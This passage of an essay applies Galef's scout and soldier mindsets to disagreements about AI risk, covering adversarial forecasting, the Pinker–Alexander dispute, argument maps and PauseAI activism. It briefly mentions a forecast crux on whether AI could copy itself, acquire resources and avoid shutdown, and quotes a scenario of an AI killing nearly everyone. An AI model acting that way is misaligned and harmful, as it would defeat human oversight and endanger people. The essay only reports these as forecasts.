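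Even when rationalists try to represent an opponent fairly, they can get it wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had given "a gross misrepresentation" of his argument about AI. Cowen, who calls himself a big fan of Alexander, said Alexander had ignored his critical point, that AI development was happening anyway. He said Alexander had also left out competition with China and the idea that people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it.

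### Galef's "un-debates"

Galef tried a gentler way of comparing views at the dinners she hosted for Open Philanthropy in 2017. She looked for important questions on which thoughtful, well-informed people disagreed. The examples she gave Wiblin included how likely superintelligent AI was to turn out well, San Francisco's housing crisis and mass incarceration. The guests were experts with different views, plus influential people from technology, finance, government and the media who had no special knowledge of the topic.

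She didn't ask the experts to persuade each other, or even to try to agree. The aim was to understand exactly what each of them believed and where their views diverged. She had found that people who set out to change someone's mind miss why that person holds the belief, and so make arguments that don't bear on it. Her hunch was that trying only to understand would change more minds in the end. She sometimes called the conversations "un-debates", because the guests discussed a real disagreement but worked on it together instead of trying to win. The double crux technique that CFAR taught was more formal and did aim at agreement. (Galef thought that easels and whiteboards would spoil a dinner.)

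Wiblin hadn't tried the double crux but was suspicious of it. He said people form their views from countless experiences, just as a painting is made of a thousand little brushstrokes, none of which makes the painting on its own. Galef largely conceded the point, saying it was "pretty rare" to find one belief that would completely reverse both people's views, and that CFAR taught the technique that way as a simplified example.

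Galef's most recent dinner had been about whether technology companies do serious harm by capturing people's attention. The guests found three or four cruxes, points on which a change of mind would at least have made someone less confident. One was empirical, since Galef doubted the data linking apps to depression and anxiety and would have taken the problem much more seriously if the research had been solid. Another was the philosophical question of what counts as harm. If people knew how an app affected them and still wanted to use it as much, Galef wouldn't say it was hurting them. The most worried guest thought technology had already corrupted people's ability to judge.

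When Wiblin asked Galef whether she had solved the problem of expert disagreement, she said she hadn't by any definition of "solve".

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person adversarial collaboration came closer to a test. The worried participants were experts on AI risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute asked the two groups to look for their cruxes together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results.

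| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not think the project's arguments had caused even these small changes.

They did find some cruxes, meaning events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said such a demonstration would worry them. But by the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

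The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the median worried participant gave 40%. So many of the sceptics thought AI was dangerous, but they expected the worst dangers to take longer to arrive.

Alexander describes a similar disagreement in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. He had taken part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, and the closest it came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to the theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theory and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither side has made a factual error or committed a fallacy. One test result can't easily settle how far to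 trust theoretical arguments in general, which may be why even the collaboration's best crux would have moved people so little. Wiblin's image of brushstrokes fits this disagreement better than a double crux does.

### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He thought any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions, not on who won over an audience. Galef would probably agree with most of this. Alexander replied on 6 October that he agreed too, and hadn't proposed the debate to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable"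 and wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him squirm.

After that opening, Alexander treats Pinker's first argument with surprising care. He quotes it in full and then answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will pass human beings. He says he needs no stranger idea of intelligence than this. Pinker had described the doomers' superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", which Alexander's argument does not require, so on this point Pinker would fail an ideological Turing test.

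Alexander also offers evidence that intelligence is more than a loose word for unrelated skills. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Across generations of AI, the systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in those skills. This is a strong reply to half of Pinker's argument, but the other half, about observation and experiment, is harder to dismiss. Alexander's most impressive example is an OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and mathematicians don't need to run experiments, while an AI designing a new weapon might have to.

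Alexander also checks Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 they had argued about whether larger models would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do them. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander treats this as more evidence that Pinker has never expected AI to get smarter than it already was. Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement also looks wrong now, but it is a weaker claim than the one Alexander attributes to him.

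Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came on 23 November. It opens by quoting the passage where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He also notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year and that their median dates were later. It is fair to quote the scenario and the caveat, but Pinker presents 2027 as the nearest thing to a date for doomsday, when the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

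Pinker has a better case against the estimated odds of extinction. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". Nobody has shown that people can forecast extinction accurately, and Pinker's bad predictions about language models don't make Alexander's figure any more reliable.

Robbins also points out that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. In her account, Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, whereas Alexander expects people to give AI control of those supplies voluntarily. This looks like a more promising crux than the meaning of "intelligence". If Pinker came to expect companies and governments to hand over that control, he would lose one of his main reasons for calm.

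Much of the bad feeling was about whether Pinker had attacked ideas or people. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, said he had never called Alexander names, and stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". But Alexander had also complained about insults by other people that Pinker had "boosted", such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male. Pinker also wrote, in a passage that Cowen reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who discuss the existential threat from AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities, namely piling one dubious assumption on another. That could be true, but it is a criticism of how a group of people think, not only of their ideas.

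Alexander was ruder than Pinker, but he took more care to answer what his opponent had written, at least on the first argument. Pinker was generous about Alexander personally but less careful in representing Alexander's position. Bensinger's complaint about the word "charity" applies here, since a reader who judged fairness by tone would probably mistake Pinker's letter for the fairer one.

### Can rules or software improve arguments?

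Rationalists have written several lists of rules for good discussion, including one by Bensinger. Davis (2023), in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, objects that such lists mix rules that follow from the laws of probability with rules that may not. The laws of physics explain why any motor works, but there is no special kind called a "physicist motor". Similarly, the laws of probability explain why some ways of arguing lead to true beliefs, and several quite different ways might. A rule against winning by tricks that work equally well for true and false claims follows from those laws. Bensinger's rule about goodwill, which favours forgiveness over punishment, doesn't obviously follow from them, although it may make conversations more pleasant.

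A commenter replied that physicists did improve motors. Engineers in the 18th and 19th centuries used mathematics and physics to make much better water wheels, and could prove they were better because a motor's performance is easy to measure. Nobody has an equally good measure for discussions, so it is hard to show that any set of rules improves them.

Davis also defends old-fashioned debate. People tend to look for arguments that support what they already think, and a debate makes use of this tendency by having two opponents each argue their own side in front of an audience. He admits that debaters rarely change their minds, and that neither side has any reason to mention evidence that would help the other. But he worries that people in friendlier discussions miss mistakes that an opponent would have caught. He notices that when he likes someone, he tends to agree with them in conversation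 without having learned anything, and the agreement doesn't last. A pleasant dinner could easily have this effect, which is another reason for Galef not to ask her guests to agree.

Alexander is pessimistic about replacing debate with something better. People often ask him to fund software that breaks arguments into premises and conclusions, and he always turns them down. He gives the example of someone who says that lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, showing that lockdowns are bad requires measuring the harm, comparing it with the benefits, and deciding how to weigh money against lives or civil rights. A diagram simple enough to read leaves most of this out. He also doubts that many people would use such software, because few go online hoping for a more careful argument.

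The Society Library, a nonprofit that makes argument maps, published a reply titled *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which its author had Claude rewrite in Alexander's style. The author agrees that no app will settle fights on Twitter and that people usually disagree about how to weigh different kinds of evidence, but says the maps are for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote the next day. The Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out.

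This answers Alexander's point about users better than his point about weighing evidence. The Library lists impressive clients, including OpenAI's policy team, but offers no evidence that any of them made a better decision because of a map. A map of the AI risk debate could show a newcomer every major argument on both sides, but not how much to trust a theoretical argument about something that has never happened.

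## Whether people worried about AI should be scouts or soldiers

Some people who have concluded that AI is dangerous protest outside the offices of AI companies. Others hold back, partly because a placard can't state how likely they think the danger is, and some give Galef's book as their reason. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI, thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson from the book.

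### Elmore's argument and the replies

*Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything* (Elmore, 7 November 2024) describes effective altruists and rationalists who shook with fear at joining a protest. They thought the AI industry might destroy the world, but they didn't want anyone to photograph them next to an "unnuanced" sign. Many worried that trying to persuade people would ruin their objectivity and told Elmore that they wanted to be scouts, not soldiers.

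Elmore replies by taking the military image literally. She argues that armies send out scouts to win battles, and that the best map is useless if nobody acts on it. Even a scout sometimes has to fight to be heard, because a superior officer may not want the report. She compares protesters to the insecticide-treated bednets that effective altruists pay for to prevent malaria. People should consider a net's possible harms before they hand it out, but once in use it has to work reliably, and in her view protesters likewise have to act without hesitating.

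She also thinks one person can do all the jobs in turn. She designed PauseAI US's programme as a scout, plans its protests as an officer and attends them as a soldier, and she believes this has made her map more accurate. She also says not every campaign needs a very accurate map, and calls the case for more time to do safety research and write regulations "kind of a no-brainer".

Many of her readers disagreed with that last step. A commenter called taoburga replied that other people had scouted just as carefully and concluded that a pause might make things worse. It could let China get ahead or drive AI companies to countries with weaker rules. Computing power that built up unused during the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Campaigning too early could also turn AI into a partisan issue before the risks were clear. Someone who stays away from a protest for these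 reasons isn't being squeamish. The commenter added that a badly run campaign can leave a cause worse off than no campaign.

Squeamishness was still part of the reluctance to protest. One reader admitted that protesting felt low-status and not very "EA". Another, Michael Dickens, had cringed at footage of a PauseAI protest and would hate to take part in one, but he ranked such protests among the most valuable things anyone could do about AI. He had noticed his distaste and set it aside when judging whether protests work, as Galef recommends.

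Elmore is clearly right that somebody has to act. But if a pause might increase the danger, the people demanding one need an accurate understanding of the risks more than most people do.

### What Galef says about activism

A commenter called quila objected that Elmore was arguing from a metaphor, since whether real armies need soldiers is a different question from whether people need soldier mindset. Elmore found the criticism pedantic. She replied that her analysis would fit easily into Galef's book, because Galef allows that soldier mindset has important times and places, and that readers have forgotten this.

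Galef had already declined to extend the metaphor this way. In *Interview: Julia Galef*, published when the book came out, Noah Smith pointed out that scouts and soldiers in a real army are on the same side, and asked what common purpose united hers. She told him he might be pushing the metaphor too far. Real scouts and soldiers share a larger goal, but hers don't, because her soldiers are protecting themselves rather than carrying out a scout's plan.

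Elmore and the people she criticises therefore both mistake campaigning for soldier mindset. Soldier mindset is a way of forming beliefs, and campaigning is something people do with beliefs they already have. A protester who has examined the evidence isn't in soldier mindset when she shouts a slogan she thinks is true, but a researcher is if he writes a careful, heavily hedged essay to defend a conclusion that suits his employer.

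Elmore's claim about times and places is half right. Galef grants that soldier mindset has benefits, but she told Smith that people can usually get them in other ways. In his review of *The Scout Mindset*, Alexander reads her as saying that both mindsets have their uses and that people currently lean too far towards the soldier's.

His review also retells her best example of a campaign run by scouts. The Humane League, an animal rights group, used to picket laboratories that tested on animals. When it checked its results, it found that the pickets rarely worked and saved few animals even when they did. Its members were willing to accept this, and they tried other tactics without giving up their cause. They found that pressuring large farming companies helped far more animals.

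Activists often can't see this because the less useful action feels better. Climate Advocacy Lab's *How to be wrong less often*, a summary of an interview with Galef, gives the example of arguing with strangers on the internet, which can affirm a person's political identity without achieving anything. In the book, Galef advises holding an identity lightly, treating it as a description and not "a flag to be waved proudly". She thinks this helps activists choose the actions with the most impact, and that people who identify strongly with a view find it harder to persuade others.

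### Does campaigning damage judgment?

Elmore calls the fear of losing one's objectivity "contamination thinking", but Galef's book gives some support to that fear. According to the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, beliefs tend to become identities when people feel embattled or proud, and having to defend a belief makes them look for evidence in its favour. Protesters often feel both and have to defend their views. As evidence that she has kept her objectivity, Elmore says she doesn't feel "mindkilled" (a rationalist term for losing one's judgment to politics), but Galef warns that feeling objective is very little evidence of being objective.

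Elmore used to take the danger more seriously. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore (2022) suggested a firm line between "discourse", which should stay free of politics, and "interventions", such as running for office. She wondered whether people involved in political campaigns should stay out of discussions about EA itself. Stefan Schubert, another effective altruist, worried that political involvement would make more arguments taboo, because people would judge them by their effect on EA's reputation.

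Elmore's protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024 is better evidence than her feelings, and it gives some support to both sides. OpenAI had revised its usage policy and then taken on work with the Pentagon, and the protest demanded, among other things, that it reverse this. In the press release, Elmore mistakenly wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, its statement of guiding principles, which would have been much more serious. She repeated the error aloud and, as she later wrote, "kind of convinced myself from hearing my own mistaken language". This is very close to what her critics fear, although it began with an accidental error rather than a wish to win.

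When she discovered the mistake, she spent hours tracking down every place she had made it. She added notes saying earlier versions had been wrong, and told the protesters in their group chat. Galef judges whether someone is a scout by this kind of conduct.

Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, accepted that the slip was honest but thought the corrected message still misled people. He said OpenAI was only working on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned customers from using its services to develop weapons. Elmore found his criticism unclear and disagreed with what she understood of it. If Samin had the facts right, though, the protest's message could have been literally true and still left people thinking OpenAI was helping to build weapons. Scout mindset is mainly about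 not fooling oneself, so it gives campaigners only limited guidance here.

### Confident and hedged messages

Galef thinks campaigners can be persuasive without claiming more certainty than they have. She distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how sure someone is about what is true, from social confidence, which is being at ease and speaking as if one is worth listening to. She cites studies in which people judged others' competence mostly by their social confidence. Listeners distrust uncertainty that seems to come from the speaker's ignorance, but they don't mind it when the world is unpredictable. So she advises speakers to explain why nobody could be certain, give an informed estimate anyway, and have a plan.

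This advice is useful to someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction. They can say calmly that the chance is about one in five, that nobody can currently estimate it much more precisely, and that no company should be allowed to take such a risk. They don't need to pretend that catastrophe is certain. Galef gives similar examples from business. Jeff Bezos told investors that Amazon had about a 30% chance of success and that they would probably lose their money, but he still raised the money.

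Yudkowsky and Soares chose a much blunter message for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title gives no probability. This doesn't make them soldiers, because people who are nearly certain would misreport their views if they hedged. But someone whose P(doom) is 20% can't honestly repeat the title as their own prediction, even at a protest.

Galef conceded to Smith that soldiers have an advantage with people who mainly want entertainment or confirmation of what they already think, but she expects scouts to do better with discerning or sceptical listeners. Her example is Charles Darwin, who spent years looking for weak points in his theory, such as peacocks' tails and sterile ants, and admitted in print where he had only a guess. Within about ten years, most scientists accepted evolution.

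Darwin had to persuade scientists, whereas a campaign for an AI treaty has to persuade voters and officials as well as experts. Galef's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of mass campaign Elmore wants to run. Some effective altruists suggest that organisations could doubt themselves in private and sound certain in public. That might win more support, but staff would hear the public version every day. Elmore's trouble with the word "charter" suggests they might come to believe it.

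### Movements and scientific communities

Galef raised a related problem with Wiblin in 2017, saying that EA might be growing too fast. A political movement should recruit as many people as possible because it needs money and votes, which anyone can give, while a scientific community must be more selective to keep its standards of discussion high. She placed EA somewhere between the two and wasn't sure how quickly it should grow.

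This contrast makes the arguments over PauseAI easier to understand. A protest needs many people, who shouldn't have to know probability theory to join, but a discussion of whether a pause would backfire needs people who can follow the argument and will say unpopular things. One solution is to have separate organisations. When Samin called for community mechanisms to prevent misleading campaigns, Elmore moved towards this solution by answering that PauseAI US is not an EA organisation and doesn't seek EA's approval.

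Separating campaigners from the people who keep to discussion harms both groups. The campaigners lose critics who might catch their mistakes, and the others can tell themselves that acting is somebody else's job.

### From scouting to soldiering, 2025 and 2026

Before Australia's 2025 election, a group called Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties' positions. The group wanted an AI Act and the national AI safety institute that Australia had already promised to create. According to the press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Greens got a tick for supporting the group's policies, while Labor and the Liberal–National coalition got question marks.

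One effective altruist commented that, as AI risks become more concrete and closer, the community should move some of its time from "scouting" to "soldiering". The commenter argued that scouts are good at finding problems and solutions, but that somebody then has to do the grinding work of politics. Galef could accept nearly all of this, because "soldiering" here means working hard on a plan. The argument is also easier to make for a safety institute than for a pause, since far fewer people who worry about AI think an institute would backfire.

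By June 2025 Elmore had become much angrier, writing that EA had "a serious courage problem" and that many of its members cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed about the courage problem and said he had struggled with it himself while working at OpenAI. He thought money, status and peer pressure strongly affect people, including those who think they are immune.

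David Denkenberger, another commenter, guessed that most effective altruists oppose both a pause and the companies' race to build more powerful AI. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought a pause would do more good later, when AI was more dangerous, and that an early voluntary one might use up the chance. Elmore said Shulman had told her he meant only pauses by one side alone, which PauseAI doesn't advocate. But in the passage Denkenberger quoted, Shulman also says that political effort is better spent on other measures first, although he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. So they disagree about timing as well as courage, and more courage wouldn't resolve the disagreement about timing.

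That September, Elmore repeated the charge at an unofficial launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), a recording of the conversation, summarises her view that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in technology circles than about reducing the risk.

PauseAI's supporters went on to lobby for an international treaty. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of the lobbying and protest, found meetings especially effective when people with technical and policy knowledge spoke together. The protest attracted limited outside attention, but the participant valued it for building solidarity and a group identity. Movements need solidarity to survive setbacks, but it also brings the risk Galef describes, because people who have protested together will find it harder to admit that the protest didn't work.

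### Honest partisans in a system that checks them

Some critics think Galef's distinction puts too much weight on individuals. One made this argument in a comment on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post about whether effective altruists close down projects too readily. The commenter argued that individuals will never be perfectly unbiased, and that plenty of scientists with soldier mindset make great discoveries. Those scientists have to argue honestly, using evidence, and their rivals have good reason to look for flaws. The commenter therefore thought the important question was whether the whole system corrects people's biases.

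The post made a similar point about courts and markets, where strong advocates on each side can lead to better results. Its author also worried that effective altruists feel pressure to seem "scouty" by giving way to critics, and so abandon good projects that needed someone to defend them. Another reader replied that scout mindset encourages scepticism, not deference, and that people who accept a criticism may simply have found it convincing.

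Galef partly agrees with the argument about systems. She told Smith that individual scientists will always be part soldier, and that recent reforms try to make the scientific process more scout-like. In blind data analysis, for example, researchers work on deliberately altered data and see the real results only after they have chosen their methods. This protects the results even when researchers badly want a particular answer.

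Arguments about AI risk have fewer of these protections. Courts have judges and rules of evidence, and scientists can repeat experiments, but there is no judge to rule on P(doom) and no way to test extinction by repeated experiment. One side may also have far more resources than the other, which can let it win without being right. Honest partisans could still be useful on narrower questions, such as whether a particular safety test works. On the largest questions, people have to rely more on their own honesty because little else will correct their mistakes.

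### When "scout" becomes a badge

People can also admire scout mindset without practising it. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argues that effective altruists are too quick to think themselves immune to motivated reasoning because they care about truth or have read Galef's book. One of Zhang's examples is a consultant who sincerely felt objective while working out the cost-effectiveness of a startup's device. Each estimate looked reasonable, but nearly every one leaned in the device's favour, so the final result was very improbable.

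An estimate of AI risk can go wrong in the same way, since it also multiplies several uncertain judgments. Someone whose job depends on AI being dangerous could guess slightly too high at each step, and someone who works for an AI company could guess slightly too low. Zhang admitted that the evidence for the critique showed only that some motivated reasoning happens in EA, and perhaps that it is common.

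Galef has said that dividing people into perfect scouts and pure soldiers is a common misunderstanding. But she also encourages readers to make scouting part of their identity and take pride in it, even though she warns that pride helps make beliefs hard to give up. She argues that pride immediately rewards people for doing something difficult, such as conceding a point. That works only while they are proud of the concession itself, because people who are proud of being the sort of person who concedes can feel just as good without conceding.

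A different mistake is to treat every feeling of resistance as bias. Brobin (2026), in *Reflections on The Scout Mindset*, credits Galef with making him less sure of himself on subjects he knows little about. He also read a book arguing that people have a profound duty to reduce existential risk, and adopted this almost completely as his worldview because he thought a scout shouldn't reject an argument just because its conclusion was extreme. He now calls this a major mistake, since he hadn't looked at the opposing arguments. This is only one case, but it resembles Galef's worry in 2017 that effective altruists trusted explicit reasoning too much.

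In a 2025 essay on "fake" and "real" thinking, Carlsmith offers a way to keep the distinction between soldier and scout without making it a badge of identity. He treats it as one of several related contrasts, such as whether a person is thinking about the world or only about their model of it, and whether they are working something out or repeating an old answer. He thinks these tend to go together but aren't the same. A person could therefore have no wish to defend a side and still think badly, for instance by adjusting probabilities without picturing what they refer to. His advice includes slowing down and remembering why the question matters. An effective altruist deciding whether to join Elmore's next protest could do both, and might then decide either to go or to stay at home.
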